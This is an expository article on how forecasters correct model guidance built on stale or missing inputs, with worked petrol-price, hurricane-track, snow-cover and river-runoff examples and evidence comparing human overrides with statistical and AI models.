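# How forecasters should adjust statistical model outputs whose inputs are out of date

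## What an out-of-date input is and what a forecaster can do about it

A statistical model is an equation, based on past cases, that relates the quantity being forecast to other measured quantities. To make a forecast, someone puts current measurements into the equation. Weather services, companies, central banks and researchers who study the progress of artificial intelligence all forecast this way, and often a person reviews the result before it goes out. Even a sound equation can give a poor forecast if a measurement came late, never came, or has since been replaced by a better one. The person in charge then has to decide whether to depart from the model, and by how much.

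A model's inputs are the measurements that go into it. Meteorologists call its output guidance because a forecaster consults it before issuing a forecast, and the term also fits models of sales or inflation. An override is a change a person makes to the guidance before it goes out as the forecast. In a rerun, the forecaster runs the same model again with newer inputs and changes nothing by hand.

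Suppose a model predicts the price of a litre of petrol, in dollars, as 0.70 plus 0.01 times the price of a barrel of oil. With oil at 80 dollars, the model's guidance is 1.50 dollars. If oil has since risen to 88 dollars, the 80 is out of date, and rerunning the model gives 1.58 dollars.

### Faults in the input and faults in the model

An input is out of date if it is older than the values the model normally uses, if it is missing, or if a better measurement has replaced it. Replacement is common with official statistics because statistical offices publish a first estimate and revise it as more data come in. Economists call each version a data vintage. The figure for a given quarter therefore depends on when a forecaster looks it up, and a figure that is only weeks old may already be superseded.

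Updating the inputs won't fix a model if the relationship it estimated no longer holds. Suppose a refinery closes, and the part of the petrol price that doesn't depend on oil rises from 70 cents to 80. With oil at 88 dollars, petrol now costs 1.68, but the model still predicts 1.58 even with an up-to-date oil price. Someone has to re-estimate the model, or override its output until there are enough new cases to do so.

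On the day itself, an out-of-date input and a faulty equation can look alike, because the forecaster sees only that the pump price differs from the guidance. To separate the two afterwards, the textbook section *Forecasting with regression* recommends comparing a forecast made without knowledge of the true inputs with one made from their true values. With oil at 88, the second forecast is 1.58. If petrol sold at 1.58, the old oil price explains the whole error. If it sold at 1.68, the old oil price explains 8 cents of the 18-cent error and the equation explains the other 10. Some inputs cannot go out of date because the calendar fixes them in advance. The textbook's forecast of Australian beer production, for example, uses only a trend and the season.

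### Why a normal lag needs no correction

Almost every input is somewhat old when a forecaster uses it, and that alone is no reason to adjust the model's output. Suppose the builder of the petrol model could only get oil prices a month late, and matched each month's petrol price with the previous month's oil price. Over the years on record, oil rose by an average of half a dollar a month, so petrol cost about half a cent more than the old oil price would imply. The fitted equation's constant already includes that half cent, making it 0.705 instead of 0.70.

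In symbols, let petrol cost *a* + *bx*, where *x* is this month's oil price. Let *x* equal last month's price plus an average drift *d* plus an unpredictable part *e*. Then

petrol price = (*a* + *bd*) + *b* × (last month's oil price) + *be*

The model's constant already includes the average drift, and its ordinary error includes the unpredictable part. If a forecaster adds another half cent to the guidance because the oil price is a month old and oil tends to rise, they are correcting for the same drift a second time.

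This allowance does not cover an unusual change. If the model used an oil price of 80 dollars and the forecaster knows that oil has since risen by 8 dollars, the guidance does not yet account for 7.5 dollars of the rise. Adding 7.5 cents to the guidance of 1.505 gives 1.58, the same figure that the model built on current prices gives.

An unusually long delay with no other news is mostly a reason for less confidence, and only slightly a reason to move the forecast. Suppose the latest oil price on file is three months old. The constant covers one month of drift, and the other two months add only a cent. The uncertainty grows much more. If oil typically moves 4 dollars up or down in a month, and each month's move is independent of the one before, it typically moves about 7 dollars in three months (4 times the square root of 3).

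All this holds only if the builder estimated the model on data with the same lag as the data forecasters later feed into it. If the builder used complete, revised records, the model makes no allowance for lateness, and even the normal lag introduces an error.

### What to do, and in what order

The first choice is to rerun the model with the new value. A rerun uses the weights that the builder estimated from many past cases and includes any knock-on effects within a larger model, and anyone with the same inputs can reproduce it.

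If the new value has not arrived, the forecaster can estimate it and run the model on the estimate. For example, if the usual oil price is missing because of a holiday but a similar grade of crude has risen by 10 per cent, 88 dollars is a reasonable substitute for the 80 on file. Such an estimate of the present or very recent past, made before the official figure appears, is called a nowcast. The forecaster uses judgement only to estimate the oil price, and the model still predicts the petrol price from it.

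Adjusting the output by hand comes after these options. It makes sense when the forecaster cannot run the model, because someone else owns it or it takes too long to run, or when the news is about the forecast quantity itself and no input reflects it.

Sometimes the forecaster knows that an input is wrong but not whether it is too high or too low. The forecaster should then leave the central figure alone and widen the range around it. If the petrol model is usually off by 3 cents, and the unknown change in the oil price adds an error of 4 cents, the combined error is about 5 cents (the square root of 3² + 4²), provided the two errors are independent. The earlier responses often call for some widening too, because an estimated input is less certain than a measured one.

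The last resort is to withhold the forecast. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores calls to its child-protection hotline for risk, but the tool displays a score only when the records hold enough information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that 7.5 per cent of referrals had no score, and staff decided those cases without one.

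### How large an adjustment should be

When the forecaster does adjust the output, the usual starting point is the discrepancy, which is the latest observation minus the value the model gives for the same moment. What remains is to decide how much of today's discrepancy will still be there at the date of the forecast. The general formula is

adjusted forecast at horizon *h* = model forecast at *h* + carry-over share at *h* × discrepancy

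where the horizon is the time between now and the date in question. Suppose petrol sells today at 1.56 and the model gives 1.50 for today, so that the discrepancy is 6 cents. A carry-over share of 1 adds the full 6 cents to next month's guidance. That suits a lasting shift, such as a new tax. A share of 0 adds nothing, which is right for a one-day pricing mistake. Most cases lie between. With a share of one half at one month and one quarter at two, the adjustment is 3 cents next month and 1.5 cents the month after, and the forecast drifts back to the guidance. Records of how quickly past discrepancies faded are the natural source for these shares.

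The formula works only if the discrepancy is also up to date. Suppose petrol sells at 1.60 today and the guidance, based on oil at 80 dollars, is 1.50, so the discrepancy is 10 cents. Rerunning the model with oil at 88 dollars raises the guidance to 1.58 and reduces the discrepancy to 2 cents. A forecaster who reruns the model but still adds the old 10 cents gets 1.68, which counts the rise in oil twice.

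This is double counting, and it usually comes from discussion more than from arithmetic. The rerun gives 1.58, and someone at the meeting proposes 1.62 because prices are clearly rising. But prices are rising because oil is, and the rerun already includes the 8 cents for oil. The extra 4 cents need a separate reason, such as a strike at the depots that has no bearing on the price of crude. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, gives the matching rule. Forecasters should adjust only for important information that the model lacks, including recent events not yet in the data. They should not adjust for patterns they think the model has missed, because people tend to find patterns in noise.

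### The case against overrides

There is a serious argument for never adjusting the output. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl examined whether experts' informal judgement predicts better than a formula. The few studies available to him favoured the formula. In his 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he cited a count of 136 studies from many fields, and informal judgement did better in no more than 5 per cent of them. More recently, Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk and found that the tools predicted offending significantly better than unaided judgement.

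The evidence is less one-sided in medicine, where doctors seem to match statistical models in some settings. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models* (2024), Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues collected 124 comparisons of how well doctors and models distinguish patients who will have an outcome from those who will not. Doctors did better in 28 per cent, models did better in 25 per cent, and the rest showed no significant difference. Models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to how often the outcomes occurred, but only four studies tested this. Of the 41 studies in the review, 39 had a high risk of bias. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006), a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that physicians were more accurate than scoring systems in the first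 24 hours after admission.

Research on criminal justice comes closer to the situation of a forecaster adjusting a model's output than contests between expert and formula do, because officials receive a risk level from a tool and may override it. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) covers 21 studies of such overrides. It uses the AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Among people whose risk level an official had changed, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it, a loss of about half the tool's advantage over chance.

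Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people under supervision in the American federal probation system and found that 10.6 per cent had their risk level overridden, nearly always upwards. About half of the overrides were discretionary, and for these the officer had to write a full justification and get a supervisor's approval. Overrides as a whole still made the predictions worse. This comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because the other half of the overrides followed standing policies, mostly for people convicted of sex offences, where the worry may be how serious a new offence would be more than how likely it is. But the paper also cites an earlier study of 58,524 assessments, in which people with an override reoffended about as often as others at their original risk level, so the overrides had not picked out riskier people.

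### When a late input justifies an exception

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then one learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 0.9, even though the formula doesn't account for injuries. The example is persuasive because such facts are rare, easy to verify and nearly decisive. The probation officers were also allowed to act on information their tool left out, but they mostly had a general impression of a person, which is much harder to verify and much less decisive than a broken leg.

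Unlike the broken leg, a late input already has a place in the model. If the forecaster can rerun the model with the new value, the formula makes the adjustment and no exception is needed. If not, the forecaster can override the output to match what a rerun would have given. This takes very little judgement, because the new oil price is on record and the model's weight of one cent per dollar gives the size of the change.

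The Allegheny hotline offers some evidence that people handle this kind of fault better. Faulty database queries temporarily returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores, which run from 1 to 20. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the true score was higher than the one displayed, and around 30 per cent of the others. These choices were supported by the investigators, who opened a case for more than half of the first group that they visited and for 15 per cent of the second. Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high, where the difference appeared only in the top band.

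The staff could still hear the call and look up the county's records, so they could find the correct values. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study does not show whether they noticed the zeros, because workers who judged each call on its merits and gave the score only some weight would have produced much the same pattern. It does suggest that an override is more likely to help when the person has the facts that the model is missing.

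For a forecaster who cannot rerun the model, a late input is close to a broken leg if the newer value is on record, the value the model used is clear, and the change is large compared with both the input's usual movements and the model's usual error. Oil at 88 dollars instead of 80 meets all three conditions, since the move is twice the normal monthly change and its effect of 8 cents is well above the model's typical error of 3 cents. A move to 81 dollars is too small, and the extra cent can wait for the next run. A rumour that exporters may cut production doesn't qualify either, because the forecaster would have to guess at the cut, its effect on oil, and how much of it the oil price already reflects.

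## How hurricane forecasters move an old model run to the storm's present position

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, always using model runs that are several hours old. Every six hours it forecasts the position of each storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind up to five days ahead. Most of the large models it consults are dynamical models, which calculate the motion of the atmosphere from the equations of physics instead of from a statistical fit to past storms. They can take hours on a supercomputer, so the forecaster can't rerun them whenever a new observation comes in. Instead, the Center moves the old run so that it starts from where the storm is now.

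### Early and late models

A forecast cycle starts at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 or 18:00 UTC and ends three hours later, when the National Hurricane Center releases its forecast. The Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) uses the 12:00 cycle as its example. The forecast is due at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American weather model, isn't ready until about 16:00. A model that finishes too late for its own cycle, as the GFS does, is called a late model. Simple statistical models run in minutes, so they are ready in time and are called early models.

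For the 15:00 forecast, the newest GFS run available is from 06:00. The European Centre's run can be older, because the National Hurricane Center lists its runs only at 00:00 and 12:00. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Hurricane Center accepts a late run up to 12 hours old, so a 00:00 run can serve the 06:00 and 12:00 cycles but not the 18:00 cycle.

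The constant in a petrol price model fitted to month-old oil prices includes an allowance for the normal lag. A weather model has no such allowance, but forecasters can do better by comparing the part of the run that has already passed with what the storm actually did. At 12:00, that part is the first six hours of the 06:00 run.

### Shifting the track

Since 1994 the Center has used this comparison to make an early version of each late model. It takes the 06:00 run, smooths the forecast, and finds its predicted position for 12:00. It then moves the whole remaining track so that this position matches the observed one.

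Suppose the 06:00 run puts the storm at 25.0N 80.0W at 12:00, but the observed position is 25.4N 80.3W. The storm is 0.4 degrees north and 0.3 degrees west of the forecast position, or about 29 nautical miles (54 km) away. Forecasters move every later point by the same amount. If the old run has the storm at 27.2N 78.8W at 12:00 the next day, the shifted run has it at 27.6N 79.1W. They also count forecast hours from 12:00 instead of 06:00, so the old run's 30-hour forecast becomes a 24-hour forecast.

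Meteorologists call the result an interpolated model. The name dates from when models gave output only every 12 hours, and the Center had to fill in the values between before shifting the forecast. The Center lists the shifted GFS as GFSI, where the final letter marks the adjustment.

In the general formula for adjusting a forecast, this shift uses a carry-over share of 1 at every horizon. It assumes that from now on the storm will move as the old run predicted, but from a different starting point. That is often reasonable, because the surrounding winds carry a hurricane along and tend to be similar 29 miles away.

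The forecaster also has to remember that the old run has already been shifted. Moving the shifted track further north because the storm is north of where the old run put it counts the same difference twice. The same applies to a consensus, which combines several models' forecasts, because the Center builds it from the shifted versions.

### Fading the intensity correction

Onderlinde's short program *interpolate_adeck* (2018) adjusts the storm's winds with a correction that fades. It first fills in the old run's wind speeds at three-hour steps. It then smooths them ten times, each time replacing a value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. In one pass, a value of 75 knots with neighbours of 60 and 66 becomes 69 (a knot is 1.15 mph).

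After moving the clock forward six hours, the program subtracts the wind speed the old run forecast for the present from the observed speed. It adds the full difference to the run's forecasts up to a chosen hour, H1, and then reduces the correction in a straight line to zero at a second hour, H2. If the observed wind is 75 knots, the old run gives 65, and the user sets H1 to 12 hours and H2 to 72, the program adds 10 knots through hour 12 and then steadily less until the correction reaches zero at hour 72.

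| Hours from now | Old run (knots) | Correction | Corrected forecast (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | +10 | 75 |
| 12 | 75 | +10 | 85 |
| 24 | 85 | +8 | 93 |
| 36 | 90 | +6 | 96 |
| 48 | 95 | +4 | 99 |
| 60 | 95 | +2 | 97 |
| 72 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The National Hurricane Center has long treated position and intensity differently. Its 2009 list of models included two adjusted versions of one hurricane model, the GFDL. Their tracks were identical, but one used an intensity correction that varied with forecast time.

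If a storm is stronger today than the old run predicted, that is weaker evidence about its strength on day four than a displacement today is about its position then. Nothing pulls a displaced storm back to the track that the old run gave it. Its strength, however, depends heavily on the sea and air around it, and warm water can support only so much wind. LGEM, one of the Center's statistical models, keeps the wind between zero and a maximum that it estimates from sea temperature. If two storms start with winds 10 knots apart and then pass through the same conditions, their winds should draw closer over the following days.

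### When a shift does not help

A full shift is too small if the storm is moving at a different speed than in the old run. In the example, the 29-mile discrepancy might have built up because the storm was travelling about 5 knots faster than predicted. If that continues, the gap will grow by more than 110 miles over the next day, but the shift corrects only the original 29 miles.

The shift is too large if the discrepancy is a passing wobble, because it carries the wobble to every later point in the forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues note that a hurricane's eye can be 5 to 10 miles or more from the smoothed track that analysts draw after the storm. A forecaster may therefore know exactly where the eye is at noon but not whether that position is representative of the storm's track.

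After a model run, a storm's centre may dissolve and re-form under a different group of thunderstorms. The program can move the old track to the new centre, but it can't recalculate how the rearranged storm will interact with the winds. Before a storm has a clear centre, the program has little to match the old track to. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* describes how, before Imelda formed, models had trouble predicting whether it would pass close to the US East Coast or stay farther out to sea. Moving each track a few miles would not have resolved that uncertainty.

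Rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is even harder to handle. If the old run shows a steady 60 knots and the storm is now at 65, the program adds 5 knots and then gradually removes them, even if the storm is about to reach 95. In 2025 the official forecasts had large intensity errors for Humberto during its rapid intensification, and they underestimated how much Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

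Human judgement seems to help here. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in Atlantic cases from 2023 to 2025 where rapid intensification was happening or forecast, official forecasts had lower errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the best only up to 36 hours. Some models and consensus forecasts did better after that, though in small samples.

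### Hurricane Melissa and the forecast discussions

The Center publishes a short discussion with each forecast, in which the forecaster describes the latest observations, the guidance and the reasons for the official forecast. These discussions are the closest thing to an override record in hurricane forecasting. The ones for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 show what they include and omit.

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October and moved slowly and erratically westward for days, according to the Weather Prediction Center's *Hurricane Melissa*. Its track was hard to forecast because, according to NOAA, the models disagreed widely, steering winds were weak, and it was uncertain how quickly the storm would develop.

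On the morning of 24 October, the National Hurricane Center forecast that Melissa would be a major hurricane, with winds of at least 111 mph, over western Jamaica four days later. Soon afterwards, the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) reported that aircraft data indicated winds of only 60 mph. The four-day position forecast was off by just 11 nautical miles, compared with a season average of about 110. Luck must have contributed to a single result that good, but the official five-day errors for Melissa were also about half the average for 2020–24.

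By 11 am local time on Monday 27 October, Melissa was a powerful hurricane close to Jamaica. In that morning's discussion, the National Hurricane Center forecaster made only minor changes to the previous track and described the new one as a blend of a corrected consensus, the average of Google DeepMind's forecasts and other consensus models. The forecaster therefore overrode the guidance only modestly, by choosing how to combine it. The forecast put the centre near or over Jamaica late that night or early on Tuesday, over eastern Cuba by early Wednesday, and near the Bahamas later that day.

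Melissa came ashore in south-western Jamaica at about 1 pm on Tuesday. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) estimated its winds at 185 mph. The storm made landfall on Long Island in the Bahamas at 22:15 UTC on Wednesday, early evening local time (The Watchers, 2026). The forecast locations were correct, but the storm reached Jamaica some hours later than the forecaster's wording suggested.

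Even the observed wind speed can involve judgement. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26* (2025), issued on Monday afternoon, the forecaster had two estimates, 145 knots from aircraft winds higher up and 155 knots from an instrument dropped into the storm, and chose 150. The shifting program uses the forecasters' estimate as its observed value, so choosing 145 would have lowered the first part of every shifted intensity forecast by 5 knots.

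In their discussion of Monday morning's track, the forecasters name the guidance but give neither the weights in the blend nor the distance between the blend and the official track. Readers can work out the distance from other records. The National Hurricane Center (2025) describes a fairly complete digital archive of model guidance since 1989 and a database of official forecast errors. The Center still counts the original forecast in its verification when an unexpected change leads to a special forecast between the regular ones.

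### How official forecasts compare with the models

Each year the Center compares its forecasts with the storm tracks that analysts reconstruct afterwards. Cangialosi and colleagues compare the official forecast with the guidance on the same set of forecast cycles, so that no model scores better because it made no forecast in the difficult ones. These are the average track errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles.

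| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind average | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Corrected consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| Simple consensus | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| European model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Statistical baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |

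The simple consensus is a plain average of several models, while the corrected consensus also uses their past performance and is meant to remove their biases. The baseline uses only the storm's recent motion, the date, a few similar facts and how past storms behaved.

The official forecast easily beat the individual physics-based models, but it was only slightly better than the corrected consensus at two and three days, and slightly worse at five. Over 2023–25 the official forecasts and the main consensus models had about the same track skill, so on average the forecasters' changes to the consensus track made little difference to accuracy. The forecasters still did better than the probation officers, whose overrides made predictions worse. Forecasters stay close to a good combined forecast, and they find out within days how each change turned out.

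Google DeepMind's system is an AI model trained on past weather and storm records, and the figures in the table are for the average of its 50 forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues say it slightly outperformed the official track forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours, but its average error was 15 to 18 per cent lower from 24 to 72 hours, which is more than a slight improvement. It was also better at long range in the eastern Pacific, with a five-day error of 87 miles against 112 for the official forecast, though that comparison includes only 49 forecasts.

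The system stood out less on intensity. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, it and the official forecast both had an average error of 14.6 knots, against 17.7 for the corrected consensus. Other AI models are more uneven across track and intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model beat its physics-based counterpart on track but showed essentially no skill on intensity.

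Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) explains that AI models also produce a forecast much faster than physics-based ones. That speed has not yet made shifting unnecessary. The DeepMind figures above are for a shifted version, and some AI models did not reach forecasters reliably on time in 2025.

One excellent season is not enough reason to follow DeepMind alone. The best model has changed almost every year since 1994, and the Center attributes the accuracy of its forecasts to relying on a consensus rather than to predicting which model will do best. For 2026 it has added DeepMind to its simple track consensus.

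### Why forecasters hold on to the previous forecast

Forecasters also compare a new forecast with the one they issued six hours earlier. Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024), in *Improved “First-Guess” Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters*, say that official forecasts must keep some continuity from one to the next to maintain public confidence. An emergency manager who orders an evacuation based on one forecast can't easily reverse it when the next one comes out. The National Hurricane Center also shifts its own previous forecast, and NCAR's *Guide to Early Cycle Track Plots* includes the shifted version among the tracks it displays.

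Continuity can also improve accuracy, because part of the change between model runs is noise. Suppose the guidance for Thursday moves 60 miles east and the forecaster moves the official track 30. If the next run moves back, the forecaster has made a needless shift of 30 miles instead of 60. But if the change was real, the forecast is still 30 miles short, and closing half the remaining gap at each cycle leaves it 15 miles short after six hours and 7.5 after twelve. Those hours may be most of the time that a town just outside the original warning area had to prepare.

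On average, this caution appears to do little harm. In the Atlantic over 2023–25, official forecasts four and five days ahead changed less from cycle to cycle than the GFS, the European model or the corrected consensus, and had lower errors. But an average is a poor guide to the few storms for which the guidance changed sharply and the change was right. Looking at successive revisions is a better check. If a forecaster has moved the track east three times in a row, and each time the guidance was already farther east, the forecaster is probably giving the old forecast too much weight.

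## How temperature and river forecasters correct the output or the model itself

Weather models calculate average conditions over grid squares that can be several miles wide, so their output has to be adjusted to give a forecast for one town. American forecasters have done this since the 1970s with model output statistics, or MOS, which are regression equations fitted to past cases that convert a model's output into a local forecast. *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024), a study of forecasts for Mount Washington in New Hampshire, traces the term to a 1972 paper by Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry of the National Weather Service.

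If the weather model usually makes a valley town 3 degrees too warm, the statistical equation subtracts about 3 degrees. It corrects errors that recurred in the years used to fit it, but not a fault in this morning's data. A temperature forecaster who spots such a fault changes the equation's output, much as the Hurricane Center shifts an old track. River forecasters can instead change the rainfall, snow or soil moisture inside the model and run it again.

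### Sizing a correction for old snow cover

Snow keeps the air above it cold because it reflects sunlight and takes up heat as it melts. A weather model therefore starts from an analysis of snow cover, a map of present conditions pieced together from satellite images and ground reports. If the map is a few days old, the temperature guidance will be too cold where the snow has since melted and too warm where fresh snow has fallen.

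Suppose a town's equation for tomorrow's high, in degrees Fahrenheit, is

high = 6 + 0.6 × (model temperature near the ground) + 0.3 × (model temperature a mile up)

The national weather model gives 34 degrees near the ground and 30 a mile up, so the guidance is about 35. But the model still has snow on the ground in the town, where it melted yesterday. The local forecaster can't rerun the model, so they have to use other evidence to correct the guidance.

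Today's error is a good place to start. Today's guidance used the same outdated snow map and was 36, but the temperature reached 43. The guidance was also 1 degree too cold in a nearby town where the ground was bare both in the model and in reality, which leaves 6 degrees of the 7-degree error to attribute to the snow map.

The forecaster can check this estimate with the equation. Suppose that in similar weather the model's temperature near the ground has been about 10 degrees higher without snow, with little difference a mile up. The equation multiplies the 10 degrees by 0.6, so the forecaster should again add 6 degrees rather than the full 10. Since the two estimates agree, the forecaster raises the high from 35 to 41.

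The correction would be smaller if tomorrow were cloudy, because the snow would have less sunlight to reflect. With a carry-over share of one half, the forecast would be 38. The overnight low needs its own estimate. Once a model run starts from a corrected snow map, the forecaster must drop the 6 degrees to avoid double counting. Some MOS equations for the first day also use the latest observed temperature, so they already include part of the discrepancy.

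Automatic bias correction would be slow to fix this. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, published in 2014, give the formula that the Center applied to its model data:

new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

If the snow map makes the forecast 6 degrees too cold every day, the formula corrects only 0.6 degrees after five days and 2.7 after thirty. The low weight is sensible for ordinary errors, since most of any one day's error is noise, but it also means that a sudden fault with a known cause will be over before the formula has corrected much of it.

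### Changing a river model and running it again

NOAA divides the water passing a point on a river into baseflow from the ground, runoff from rain and melting snow, and water arriving from upstream. To predict these, a river model tracks how much water the snow and soil in each basin hold. According to *Flood forecasting*, an account of methods at the California Nevada River Forecast Center, forecasters there checked the model against the past several days to several weeks of river flow and could then adjust it at each forecast point.

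River forecasters made these adjustments with run-time modifications, commands that change a model's data or stored values when it runs. The National Weather Service's software manual *Program FCST Function FCEXEC Run Time Modifications (MODs)* (2008) lists dozens of them. A forecaster can multiply the water entering the soil, change the area under snow, speed up melting, reset the soil moisture, or switch a period's precipitation from snow to rain. The Weather Service has since moved to newer software, which still allows such changes.

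Suppose early reports show 20 mm of rain on a basin whose soil can absorb 12 mm. In the model, the other 8 mm runs off into the river. Late gauge reports then raise the rainfall estimate to 30 mm. The forecaster multiplies the rainfall input by 1.5 and reruns the model, and runoff rises to 18 mm because the soil still absorbs only 12 mm. Multiplying the old runoff by 1.5 would have given 12 mm, which is a third too low.

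Forecasters risk correcting the wrong part of the model. Suppose the rainfall really was 20 mm, and the extra 10 mm of water came from snow melting faster than the model calculated. Raising the rainfall to 30 mm reproduces today's flow exactly, but the model's snowpack now includes 10 mm of water that has already gone down the river. At the next thaw, the model will release that water a second time. Forecasters can detect this mistake by measuring the snow again, but not from the river gauge alone.

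A temperature forecaster runs less of this risk, because adding 6 degrees to tomorrow's high doesn't change the weather model. The adjustment is also easy to trace, since anyone with both the guidance and the forecast can subtract one from the other. A river command shows which quantity the forecaster changed and by how much, but finding its effect on the flow means running the model with and without the command.

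River forecasters can more easily keep several outputs consistent, because rerunning the model with the extra rain raises the runoff in that rain's basin and then the flow at each point downstream. A temperature forecaster who raises the high to 41 still has to check the hourly temperatures, the humidity and whether any precipitation will fall as rain or snow. The forecasts for neighbouring towns need checking too. *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) explains that the Weather Service's main product is now a database of digital forecasts instead of the text forecasters once typed.

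### How forecasters compare with temperature guidance

Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts versus Model Output Statistics*, compared Weather Service forecasts with MOS forecasts at 30 American stations from July to early November 2003. They also tested a simple consensus of the MOS forecasts from four weather models. The figures are average errors in degrees Fahrenheit.

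| Forecast | High, day 1 | Low, day 2 | High, day 2 | Low, day 3 | Days with a large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service forecasters | 2.04 | 2.26 | 2.51 | 2.60 | 3.64 |
| Consensus MOS | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.52 | 2.43 | 3.48 |
| Best single MOS overall | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.95 | 2.58 | 3.63 |

The forecasters clearly beat the best single MOS forecast on highs, but the average of four MOS forecasts was about as good as they were on highs, better on lows, and slightly better on the chance of rain in every period. The forecasters also did no better than this average on days when the high or low differed by at least 10 degrees from the day before, even though human judgement might seem most useful then.

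*The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus* (Mass and Baars, 2005) extended the work to a full year, August 2003 to August 2004, at 29 locations. The consensus matched or beat the forecasters at nearly all locations, and a weighted version did even better. Forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

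The results for large day-to-day changes and unusual temperatures are compatible. A cold front can lower the temperature by 20 degrees overnight, but weather models predict fronts well, so a large change from yesterday is weak evidence that the guidance is wrong. Temperatures far from the seasonal norm appear less often in the data used to fit the equations, so forecasters have more chance to improve on the guidance.

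Novak and colleagues studied longer-range forecasts of high temperatures, three to seven days ahead. Over 2007–12, at 448 points across the United States, forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center had errors 7 to 9 per cent lower than MOS guidance that was eight hours old when they issued their preliminary forecast. Some of that advantage could have come from newer information, so the researchers also compared the same forecasts with the next MOS guidance, which came out four hours after the forecasters had finished. The forecasters' errors were still 4 to 5 per cent lower.

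The forecasters improved on the guidance most when they changed it most. In 2012, small changes to MOS reduced the error by about 5 per cent, while changes of 8 degrees or more, which were rare, reduced it by nearly 15 per cent. Spotting faults in MOS does not explain all of this gain, because forecasters could also use a European model that this MOS did not. When the researchers corrected the European group of forecasts for recent errors, its average was more accurate than the forecasters five to seven days ahead.

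The newest comparison, *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024), describes how verification results persuaded Australian meteorologists to rely mainly on automated temperature guidance and change it little. In the following seasons, their forecasts improved by more than a day at shorter lead times, so a three-day forecast, for example, was at least as accurate as a two-day forecast had been. Better guidance or easier weather in those seasons might explain part of the gain, but this is still strong evidence against routine editing.

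The Australian meteorologists continued to adjust the guidance in extreme heat, where they believed they were improving it, and they seem to have been right. On a measure that counts only performance above each station's 97th percentile, roughly the hottest 11 days of a year, the gain was about one day at short lead times. The ordinary average error showed no such gain because so few days are that hot, so an office that judged the edits by that average would have concluded that they were useless.

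### How forecasters compare with rainfall guidance

For rain, Novak and colleagues used the threat score, which is the share of places with at least an inch of rain both forecast and observed in 24 hours, out of all the places where that much was either forecast or observed. Over two decades, the forecasters' first-day score was 20 to 40 per cent higher than those of two American weather models. It was 5 to 15 per cent higher than the European model's in 2008–12.

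An automated blend of many models, corrected for bias, eliminated that lead. In 2012 it did about as well as the forecasters for one-inch amounts in both first-day and third-day forecasts, although it was ready about an hour before their deadline for the first day.

Lead time mattered more for extreme rain of at least 3 inches. In 2012, the forecasters beat both the main American model and the European one in first-day forecasts, but by the third day they had no significant advantage over either. Forecasters work mostly from current observations for the first 6 to 12 hours and rely almost entirely on blending the models beyond 36 hours. Even on the first day, the automated blend was about as good as the forecasters on extreme rain.

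### What forecasters write down

Each local Weather Service office publishes an area forecast discussion several times a day. The forecaster describes the expected weather, the models they relied on and where they are least confident. A forecaster correcting for an outdated snow map might write that the guidance is too cold because the model still has snow on the ground. Many discussions give only that explanation. For a full override record, the forecaster would add that the guidance was 35 degrees and the forecast 41, and that the correction should end when the snow map is updated.

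The national centres have kept notes on the models' starting conditions, so local forecasters don't have to find every bad input themselves. In its model diagnostic discussions, the Weather Prediction Center has compared a model's starting analysis with observations and judged whether any errors were large enough to spoil the forecast. Duty meteorologists at the national computing centre also list weather balloon reports that arrived late or not at all.

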